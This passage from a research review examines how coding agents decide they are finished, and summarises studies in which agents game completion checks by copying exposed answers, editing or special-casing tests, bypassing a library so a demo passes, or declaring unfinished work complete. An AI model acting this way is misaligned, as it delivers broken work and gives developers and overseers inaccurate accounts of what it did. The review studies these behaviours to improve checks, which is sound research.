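Agents in LoopsBench had instructions not to stop at a partial fix or a first passing check, yet restarting them still produced more finished work. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), which examined runs on two benchmarks of long tasks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE, also suggests that agents often stop well before they have to. On AutoLab, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent chose to stop, at a median of 32% of the allowed budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, at a median of 53% of that time.

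*Long-Horizon Scaling* concludes that handing in work leads agents to stop. Running out of useful ideas doesn't seem to explain the stops, because among runs of the same kind, an agent that had improved its result recently was more likely to stop than one that had been stuck for a while. The odds of stopping fell by 35% to 41% with each doubling of the time since the last improvement. Agents also weren't stopping because they had just reached their best result. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% to 30% of the time, compared with 44% to 47% for the other submissions in the same runs.

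In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu draws on experience training such agents to describe a possible mechanism. The agent guesses in its written reasoning which tests an evaluator will probably run, writes a couple of easy tests of its own, passes them, and declares the task finished. In an extreme example that Fu takes from earlier work by Google DeepMind, the agent tests only that a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

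Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent doesn't tamper with anything or exploit a loophole. In this report's terms, the agent has written its own completion check and made it too weak, so the program is a false positive from the start. Fu reports that a crude outer loop that forces the agent to continue can help a lot, but doesn't claim to know why agents behave this way. Extra rounds should help most when the agent has a better check to run, since otherwise it could keep passing the same easy tests.

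Some researchers now study the decision to stop separately from the ability to write code. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *LoopArena* (2026), each model tested directs the same coding agent. After each round, the directing model reads a summary and decides what the agent should do or verify next, or whether to stop. The best directing model reached a strict success rate of 36.25% on full tasks. That figure also reflects the coding agent's limits, but it leaves plenty of room for better decisions about when a program is ready.

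### Agents that continue after they are right

On smaller repairs, agents often have the opposite problem. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of an agent's run on SWE-bench tasks. After the run, they ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw, on each distinct version. This let them find the first version that passed and see what happened to it afterwards. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

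In runs that reached a passing version, the agent's first edit to the source code passed 38% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. The agents usually kept working after that, and in the main experiments the median successful run spent 35% to 60% of its steps after the first passing version. The agents spent most of those steps running tests and reading code. In most settings, only 2% to 6% of those steps were further edits, so a long run gave the agent fewer chances to change the program than its step count suggests.

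Between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a passing version later broke it and ended with a failing one. The model Laguna-XS.2 had the largest loss in the main experiments, on tasks in nine programming languages. It solved 48% of them, and by Cim and colleagues' figures it would have solved about 52% if each run had ended at its first passing version. In another 31% of its runs that reached a passing version, it broke the code and then repaired it before the run ended.

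No agent could follow that stopping rule, because it would need the results of tests it can't see. Some of the later testing is also the agent's only way to find out that it has finished. And a patch can pass the official tests and still be wrong, so a later edit might occasionally fix a fault that those tests miss. With these reservations, the study helps bound the risk that an agent will ruin a good program by continuing. On these tasks, that happened in fewer than one in ten of the runs that had produced one.

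Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, classified 914 failed runs in which an agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. They judged that in 39.7% of these runs the agent had reached the right code and then abandoned or overwritten its own progress. The problem therefore seems far more common in this study, but most of these cases involve repeated edits to the right file that did not survive, and those edits may not have been correct. In 97 runs, an earlier edit shared more than half of its text with the developers' fix, but even an edit that similar can contain a serious mistake.

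In five runs, the earlier patch was identical to the developers' fix, and the agent later destroyed it. Kim and colleagues submitted the five saved patches, and all passed the full tests. But the researchers had picked out those patches by comparing them with the known answer, which a developer wouldn't have. A version of their method that used agreement between parallel runs instead of the known answer raised GPT-5's success rate by 3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

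## Experiments that change the check

Some experiments keep the agent and the task the same but change the completion check, to test whether a better check stops agents from submitting wrong programs.

### More visible tests

Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench tasks with three sets of visible tests. The default set tests one feature at a time. A larger set adds tests that combine features, and the fullest set adds combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. The held-out suite stayed the same.

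On the SQL database task, adding combinations cut the gap between visible and held-out test results from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed, no matter how many tests the agent could run.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that more tests help an agent that can build the combined behaviour but has no signal that something is missing. If the combinations are too hard for the agent, more tests don't help and can do harm. The researchers suggest this happened on the compiler, where the agent struggled with a larger set of tests that placed conflicting requirements on tightly connected code. The reference compiler passes every test, so the requirements can only have conflicted within the agent's own design.

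This explanation fits the database well, because a failing test that joins and groups in one query exposes the agents' usual fault, the lack of a shared record of columns. But with only 11 held-out tests, a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests. The gap can also shrink without any change in the program, because the visible score can fall if it includes the new, harder tests. This makes the compiler result look worse. An agent that struggles with the visible tests scores lower on them, so the gap could have grown only if the held-out score fell further.

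A bigger suite can also leave out a whole category of behaviour. Carlini's compiler passed a suite of over 900 programs, all of them valid C. Adding more valid programs would not have exposed its failure to reject invalid ones.

### A library that nothing used

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied a fault that more tests of the same kind would not catch. They asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, moving it from the React web framework to Angular. The result had to be a reusable library, so that other developers could import its sorting, row selection and column resizing into their own applications. The instructions asked for the library to be written as standalone building blocks, "not as monolithic demos".

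The working React table served as the specification, so an agent could look up any behaviour it was unsure about. The check was 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. The React table passes all of them. Because the table is a library with no page of its own, the tests need a demo application that displays it.

The agent was GitHub's Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each model made three runs in each of three conditions:

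- **No tests.** The agent decided for itself when it had finished, and the researchers ran the 222 tests afterwards.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests whenever it liked. It received their names and results but could not read their source, and its instructions told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The agent had the same tests, but its instructions omitted the warning and some of the advice on how to work.

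Ma and colleagues scored the table and also traced four of its features through the code: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column below shows the number of runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one of these features.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
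| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They had relied on their own unit tests, which didn't exercise the table the way a user would. One Claude agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because its unit tests "cover the logic".

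When agents had the tests, every agent that ran them scored 221 or 222. The GPT run that scored 161 never ran them. But in seven of the other eleven runs, the demo did some or all of the library's work. In 12 cases, the library contained code for a part of the table, but the demo used its own copy instead of calling the library. In another eight, the library had no code for that part. One GPT agent put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

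Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. In one GPT run, they replaced the library's code for changing a column's width with code that does nothing, then reran the 29 resizing tests. All 29 still passed, so the tests did not depend on the library. The same change in a Claude run that also scored 222 made 12 of the 29 fail. They did the same for all 12 unused parts, and the test results never changed. In the three comparison cases where the demo did use the library, disabling a part made 7 to 15 tests fail.

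The tests could not detect whether a behaviour came from the library or the demo, although the request depended on that difference. In the seven runs that bypassed the library, at most one of the 222 tests failed. The usual explanations for a misleading pass don't apply, because the tests required only behaviour the agents were supposed to reproduce, and the agents could not read the source code to copy answers from it. Held-out browser tests would have run on the same demo and probably found nothing wrong, so the gap between visible and held-out results could be zero while the developer received an unusable library.

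Removing the tests would not be a good remedy, because the best results in the experiment came from four of the six Claude runs with tests. These four passed all 222 tests, and their demos used the library throughout. However, all three Claude runs without tests included a manifest for publishing the library and at least ten files of unit tests, while none of the six with tests included either.

The tests also made runs much longer. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without them and for 65 to 221 minutes with them, running the suite 35 to 114 times. The experiment changed both the check and the loop length, so it can't separate their effects.

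### How far eighteen runs go

Ma and colleagues defend their small sample by arguing that one well-controlled case can establish that something happens and how, though not how often. This is right for the central finding, because disabling the library shows whether a particular demo used it, and more runs could not change that answer.

The comparisons between conditions are weaker. Claude bypassed the library in two of the three runs without the warning and in none of the three with it. Even if the warning had no effect, two bypasses among six runs would both fall in the group without the warning one time in five. The instructions also differed in several other ways, and Ma and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the warning's effect.

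The comparison with the no-test condition is uneven. An agent can move behaviour into a demo only if it writes one, and none of the agents without tests delivered a demo the tests could use. The researchers wrote those six demos by hand and made them call the libraries, so the zeros in the first two rows of the table partly reflect the setup. One of the six libraries, from Claude, had no code for navigating its table with the arrow keys. The audit lists its keyboard navigation as sound, although the researchers' demo supplied that behaviour.

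The imbalance doesn't explain everything. All six libraries from the no-test condition had their own code for selection, sorting and resizing. Three of the runs with tests produced either no library or one that lacked at least one of these.

### Gaming or incompetence

Ma and colleagues find evidence both that the agents were gaming the tests and that they did not realise the library had to do the work. Component developers routinely build a demo that uses their library, so an agent should know that the demo is only a means of testing. One GPT agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked selection, sorting and resizing. But agents also announced finished libraries that their code did not contain, which suggests that they had not noticed the problem.

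The GPT agent's stated plan is good evidence of a deliberate shortcut in that run, but similar wording elsewhere is weaker evidence. For example, a Claude agent planned to "make sure every story matches the test names exactly" (a story is one page of the demo), but its demo used the library throughout. The 12 unused parts also look more like confusion than cheating, because the agents wrote the same behaviour twice when calling the library would have been less work.

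A developer can guard against the fault without knowing which explanation is right. The completion check could disable each part of the library in turn and require some tests to fail. An agent with access to this rule could still pass by adding a pointless call to the library, but the ordinary version of the fault would no longer pass.

### Measuring a suite before trusting it

Mutation testing is an old technique that deliberately introduces bugs into a program to see whether its tests fail. Developers more often use coverage, which takes less computation. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, so full branch coverage requires every condition to come out both true and false.

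The two-walk sorter shows how little this can guarantee. A single test, [2, 1], covers all of it. The first walk swaps the two numbers, and the second makes no swap because they are already in order. Every statement has run and the condition has been both true and false, but the function can't sort [4, 3, 2, 1].

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test that fails on a mutant *kills* it. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants the tests kill, excluding any that behave exactly like the original.

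Take a correct sorter that walks through a list of *n* numbers *n* − 1 times, swapping two neighbours whenever the left one is larger. Three possible mutants are:

| Change | On [2, 1], [1, 3, 2] and [3, 2, 1] | With [4, 3, 2, 1] added |
|---|---|---|
| Swap if the left number is smaller | Killed | Killed |
| Walk twice instead of *n* − 1 times | Survives | Killed |
| Swap if the left number is larger or equal | Survives | Survives |

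The mutant that walks twice is the false positive from the original sorting example. Its survival shows that the suite can't distinguish it from a correct sorter, and adding a test with four numbers in descending order fixes this. No test can kill the last mutant, because swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. If that mutant is excluded, the new test raises the mutation score from 50% to 100%. No program can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent to the original. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore leaves equivalent mutants in its calculation, on the grounds that they are usually rare.

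A perfect mutation score shows only that the check rejects the mutants someone tried. For example, no small change to a real sorter produces a lookup table, so a check with a perfect score could still accept one.

### Do these scores predict anything?

For tests that people wrote, the research favours mutation testing over coverage as a measure of a suite's quality. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which coverage was not strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness after controlling for the suite's size. The paper also cites evidence that suites which kill more mutants catch more real faults. The coverage result is consistent with the experiments on older repair tools, where higher statement coverage did not produce better patches.

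In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, some coverage measures and the mutation score helped predict which models' tests would catch the real bug. Coverage was no longer reliable when the models worked from the buggy code.

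Mutation testing could not work on the buggy code, because the method starts from a program that passes its tests. A test that exposes the bug fails before anyone makes a mutant, so the procedure would discard the tests the developer needs. This is a serious problem for a coding agent that writes its own tests, since its program is the one in doubt. A developer can avoid the problem by scoring the suite on a trusted program, but often doesn't have one.

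Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined what happens when models write both the code and the tests. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models and discarded 43,272 whose faults almost any test would reveal. From the rest, they kept the fault that was hardest to detect for each task, 6,066 in all. They then assembled small test suites that reached the highest available statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

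A test suite *triggers* a fault when it runs an input on which the faulty program gives a different output from a correct one. It *detects* the fault if it also marks that output as wrong. The suites triggered 33% of the faults when chosen for statement coverage, 39% for branch coverage and 32% for mutation score, but detected only 1% to 2%. The models had written the expected outputs while looking at faulty code, and often recorded what the code did instead of what it should do. Hiding the code and supplying the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

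These figures describe the hardest faults, so they greatly understate how well the tests would do on an ordinary mix. They suggest that a developer should worry about expected outputs before coverage. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites supporting evidence from earlier work, in which the number and quality of a suite's assertions predicted its effectiveness but coverage did not. If the expected outputs come from a reliable source, as in SpecBench, the relevant measure is whether the tests trigger the faults, and they did not trigger most of the hard ones.

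*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) combined mutation testing with an agent loop. One agent turned a specification into visible and hidden tests. Another kept revising a prompt for an assistant, such as one that approves expenses, until the visible tests passed. A third then wrote faulty versions of the finished prompt to see whether the visible tests would catch them. The loop revised a prompt instead of a program, but it worked the same way.

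The surviving mutants exposed blind spots in the tests. One suite failed to catch an assistant that made up numbers. In another case, a mutant that skipped the required step of consulting a runbook (the written procedure for handling an incident) survived in both completed runs. When Rehan changed the specifications and repeated the process, every successful run had a perfect mutation score, meaning the visible tests killed every valid mutant, but the prompts passed only 78% of the hidden tests on average. Each specification listed only five to seven faults to try. Rehan also never ran the process without mutation testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether mutation testing improves the result.

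Better mutants would resemble the mistakes that agents make. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a language model writes 280 plausible but wrong repairs for each bug, and a test for the bug has to reject them. Some fix only part of the faulty code, and others add a special case for the tested input. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model the existing tests and asks for a faulty program that passes them, then uses a much larger suite to confirm the fault. This method could produce the lookup table that ordinary mutation would miss, but it still needs a larger suite or a known fix to establish which programs are wrong.

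### Formal specifications

A formal specification states in logic what a program must do for every permitted input. A verifier, such as the one built into the programming language Dafny, tries to prove that the code meets the specification. When the completion check is a proof, it covers every permitted input, including those that tests would miss. Neither the two-walk sorter nor the lookup table could pass, because there is no valid proof that they sort every list.

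The specification can still be too weak. If it requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that each number appear as many times in the output as in the input.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a model that exploited this sort of omission. Tan trained a small language model to write Dafny programs, with a reward of 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But in one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model wrote a program that returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it.

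Tan inspected only five tasks at each stage of training, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from weak specifications. Tan also counts a case where the specification included a function that calculated the answer and the model called it. This taught the model little about programming, but the program was correct, so it was not a false positive.

Tan then filtered a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, keeping the 1,149 that seemed faithfully specified and not too easy. During training on these tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The filter removed easy tasks as well as badly specified ones, so the lower reward doesn't measure how much the model had been gaming the check.

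Careful review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *AxDafny* (2026) converted 250 competition problems into Dafny and checked the specifications by hand. A language model that compared them with the original problems still flagged 14 (5.6%) as not matching, and these were then corrected. *AxDafny* also tried to verify programs that returned a constant or nothing, and none passed in the 234 tasks where this test could be run. The test is a form of mutation testing applied to a specification, and it would have caught the cowbell task.

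Letting the agent write its own specification makes the problem worse. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model rewarded for writing specifications that a verifier could prove learned to write weak, trivially true ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the hard part becomes translating what someone wants into the right specification.

An agent can also tamper with a proof by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that checks for both by comparing the submitted specification with the original and searching for unproved assumptions. During training, a program that fails the audit scores lower than an untampered attempt with an incomplete proof.

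Their most useful experiment for coding loops used real bug reports from Python projects, each with a formal specification of the behaviour that the fix required. The agent had to write a small Python program, prove that it met the specification, and write a patch for the project itself. Withheld tests then checked the patch.

| | Before training | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|
| Small program fully verified | 76.1% | 88.1% |
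| Patch passed the withheld tests | 59.6% | 72.5% |

Before training, the agent had a complete proof and a failing patch for at least 16% of the reports. The proof was valid, but it applied to the small program, not the patch. Much as in *Building to the Test*, the check examined something other than what the developer would use. Training improved both numbers, so working on the proof may have helped the agent understand the bug. However, the experiment included no agent trained to write patches without proofs.

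Developers can avoid this mismatch by verifying the code they release. Slides from the Lean project (2026), which maintains a widely used proof checker, describe engineers on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library, proving properties of their colleagues' Rust code as written.

An agent-built compression library, lean-zip, shows how much such a proof can cover. Claude Code worked on the project, led by the Lean developer Kim Morrison, for roughly 660 sessions over about two months in 2026. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes its main theorem, which guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns exactly the original. No finite test suite could establish that. But the theorem alone doesn't require the output to be smaller, so it would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged.

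*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports running the library 105 million times on generated inputs and finding no memory errors in the application code. The two bugs found were outside the proofs. One let an attacker crash the program through an unverified part that handles archive files, and the other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a bug in the proof checker itself, since fixed, that made Lean accept a false proof.

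## Experiments that offer a deliberate shortcut

An agent can write a wrong program that passes its tests either by mistake or on purpose. The agents that wrote a SQL database with no shared record of columns seem not to have noticed the problem, but the agent that stored another compiler's answers in a table can hardly have done so by accident. Because pass rates don't distinguish mistakes from deliberate shortcuts, researchers have built tasks that contain a known shortcut and examined what agents wrote, to learn how often they take a shortcut they recognise.

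An agent can take a shortcut by copying answers it finds in its workspace, writing special cases for the tested inputs, editing the tests, or interfering with the code that compares and reports results.

"Recognising" a shortcut can mean only that an agent knows where its score comes from, or that it also knows the person who set the task would object. The experiments give much better evidence for the first kind of knowledge than for the second.

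### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for 103 contest problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks so that they contradicted the written task. One version of each task has a single wrong expected value, and the other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate serves as its cheating rate.

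GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong value.

A pass proves that the program breaks the specification, but it doesn't quite prove that the agent knew it did. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from using outdated setting names. The model kept giving the old names priority, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Other cases leave less doubt. In one, a function counts how many times the test has called it and changes its answer on the second call.

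Hiding the test files reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Read-only access restored most of the lost performance and stopped agents from editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing them, but it didn't stop agents from writing special cases. These results support the earlier prediction that an agent that games its check will get more wrong solutions accepted when it can read or edit the tests.

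Repeated submissions mattered much less. Averaged over the models, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. This tests loop length fairly directly, and most of the cheating occurred even without the extra rounds. A developer can't weigh the three-point rise in passes directly against the five-point rise in cheating, though, because few real tasks have tests that contradict their specification.

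Some of the cheating seems to happen because agents have no other way to end the run. When they could end it by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested agents on their benchmark AgentPressureBench, which has 34 machine-learning tasks built from Kaggle datasets of tables, text and images. The agent can see the training data and a public evaluation file that includes the correct answers, but not a private evaluation set. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one, however good the score is, for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen agents attempted every task three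 times, for a total of 1,326 runs.

Language models reviewed the code from each round, and a run counted as exploitative if any round used the public answers as a shortcut. This happened in 403 runs (30%), on all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but its rates for each model family fit 403. GPT models mostly copied the answers into their predictions, while Claude models mostly trained on them. On a Japanese character recognition task, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score and a private score of zero.

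Among runs that exploited the answers, the median first exploit came in round 7 for GPT models and round 10 for Claude models, so a five-round trial would have missed more than half of these runs. A run counts as exploitative after a single exploit, so the share of exploitative runs can only rise with length, whether or not agents become more inclined to cheat as a run goes on.

Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone, using three tasks and four agents with one run each. The main experiment had used the high setting.

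| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

By round 5, agents had exploited the answers in 3 of the 12 runs under low pressure, 7 under medium pressure and 9 under high pressure. The count was only 5 with the hostile user, but with 12 runs in each row, the difference between 9 and 5 could be chance. The mildest user got the best private performance in the table, although the paper's text puts the peak at medium pressure. One likely reason for the mildest user's result is that a run ends when the public score is perfect, so an agent that copies the answers in round 4 has no later rounds in which to improve its model.

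There is little doubt that an agent whose code copies a column of answers knew where its score came from. It is less clear whether the agent knew that the user would object, because the default instructions told agents that the file contained the answers and asked them to improve the score "while respecting the task contract", but did not forbid using the answers.

### Shortcuts hidden in the data

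*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts that an agent can ignore. In one of its three synthetic tasks, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table, and each row belongs to an entity such as a device. Every device has its own offset, which can't be worked out from the other columns. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can do well on that test by averaging each device's known values. This method fails on the hidden test, which contains only new devices.

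In another task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the last task, the labels are random, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

Seven agents attempted 180 runs each, and two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as gaming on average. The rate was 82.5% for the device task, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

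The 57.1% figure overestimates deliberate cheating because the judges' instructions also covered ordinary optimisation that settled on the wrong goal. Averaging a device's past values is sensible if the same devices will appear again, and in half of the runs agents had no reason to expect different ones. In the other half, a validity rule told agents not to keep any improvement that seemed to depend on duplication or entity overlap. The judges still classified 54.0% of those runs as gaming, which is stronger evidence of deliberate cheating.

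Prasad and colleagues also had another model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges called gaming. It found some awareness in 92.4% of them, but a third of the 681 contained only general remarks about overfitting or generalisation. In 59.3%, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method, and most of these agents presented the shortcut as a success. The clearest deliberate shortcuts are the 16.6% of runs in which the agent questioned the method's validity and submitted the result anyway.

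### When an instruction not to cheat works

An explicit ban on using the public answers cut exploitation in AgentPressureBench from 100% to 8.3%. BaitBench's validity rule lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. ImpossibleBench produced both kinds of result:

| Experiment | Agents | Weaker wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, three tasks | Four agents | 100% | 8.3% |
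| Zhong and colleagues, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Prasad and colleagues, all tasks | Seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict. The 8.3% is one run out of 12, so it is imprecise, but a fall from 12 runs to one is too large to dismiss. The choice of models doesn't explain much either. Three of the four agents in that experiment were also tested in BaitBench, where the validity rule lowered the rate by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4, 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.6.

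The starting instructions probably explain part of the difference. AgentPressureBench's default prompt didn't forbid using the answers, so adding the ban gave agents new information. BaitBench already banned direct use of the test answers in both conditions, and the validity rule supplemented that ban.

The wording also seems to matter. In AgentPressureBench, a softer reminder to treat the answers as a held-out test left exploitation at 75%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 reread that reminder, decided not to train on the answers, and then copied them into its submission. The stricter ban named training, tuning and direct prediction, so it was harder to read as allowing this. Under BaitBench's rule, agents had to work out for themselves whether an improvement depended on a flaw in the data. Similarly, strict wording may have worked better on the contest problems because a contradiction between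 a short problem and its tests is easier to spot than one spread across the files of a large project.

Clearer wording wouldn't fully prevent gaming. On BaitBench's coin-flip task, agents often used the test answers to compare candidate models, even though a rule specifically banned this. The validity rule also changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. Among matched runs that gamed the task, the share in which the agent questioned the shortcut's validity was 9.7% without the rule and 26.5% with it. Asking agents to rate the validity of each experiment didn't reduce gaming. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the gaming rate was 55.6% without the ratings and 56.3% with them.

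When a developer can find the shortcut, removing it is more dependable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or get around with tempting shortcuts. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing the grader's files from the workspace, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks.

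### Whether stronger models cheat more

In AgentPressureBench, agents that did better on the private data also exploited the public answers more often. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30 (1 would mean identical rankings). In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out results.

The two benchmarks largely measure different things. Most of SpecBench's gap comes from features that don't work together, and more capable models are better at integrating features. AgentPressureBench counts only the use of exposed answers, which depends on whether an agent recognizes the shortcut and chooses to take it.

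The experiments also differ in what honest work can achieve. A correct program gets a perfect score on SpecBench. In a pilot for AgentPressureBench, the user asked for 95% accuracy on a task where private accuracy stayed near 81%, so honest improvement was unlikely to satisfy the request. No honest solution can pass ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more there too, and that agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier.

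On tasks that do have honest solutions, however, Thaman found that models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. Together, these results suggest that ability reduces a model's need for a shortcut when it can solve the task honestly, and makes a shortcut easier to find when it can't.

Ability probably does not fully explain the exploit rates in AgentPressureBench. The 13 agents come from only four model families, so differences in how companies train their models could produce much of the correlation between ability and exploitation. The exploit rate was 61.0% for GPT models and 27.3% for Claude models, while the LLaMA models almost never exploited the answers. In ImpossibleBench, the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, despite being more capable.

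### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share code can also pick up shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using ImpossibleBench problems with one wrong expected value. The instructions always forbade special cases for test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

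When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' previous submissions, where a program had marked those that passed the visible tests as accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, adding one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%, so the effect was not due only to some problems being more likely to lead to cheating.

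Surprisingly, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated without any example of cheating in view. One sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, seems to account for much of this. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated, though they belonged to teams with an empty record, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. The result matters for ordinary loops because a developer who tells an agent to continue until the tests pass has told it much the same thing.

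Evidence suggests that accepted cheats spread both because agents take the acceptance as permission and because they see a method that works. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, even though agents saw the same code. But rejected cheats also spread. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated anyway.

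A single agent in a loop could similarly copy a cheat from its own earlier work. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own previous attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. An outer loop that restarts an agent on its old files may therefore preserve a shortcut that the check has accepted.

Clearing the agent's memory between tasks may help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

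In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents worked better before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

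Models also differ in how readily they take a shortcut, and these differences don't carry over from one experiment to another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models code written by an agent that had learned to game its tests. When shown ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the shortcut in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

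When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the test output, it later used the shortcut in 24.9% of cases. Only failed attempts led to further rounds, so these problems are probably harder than average and the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the results show that an agent that doesn't use a shortcut on its first attempt may use it later in the loop.

### How training could teach the habit

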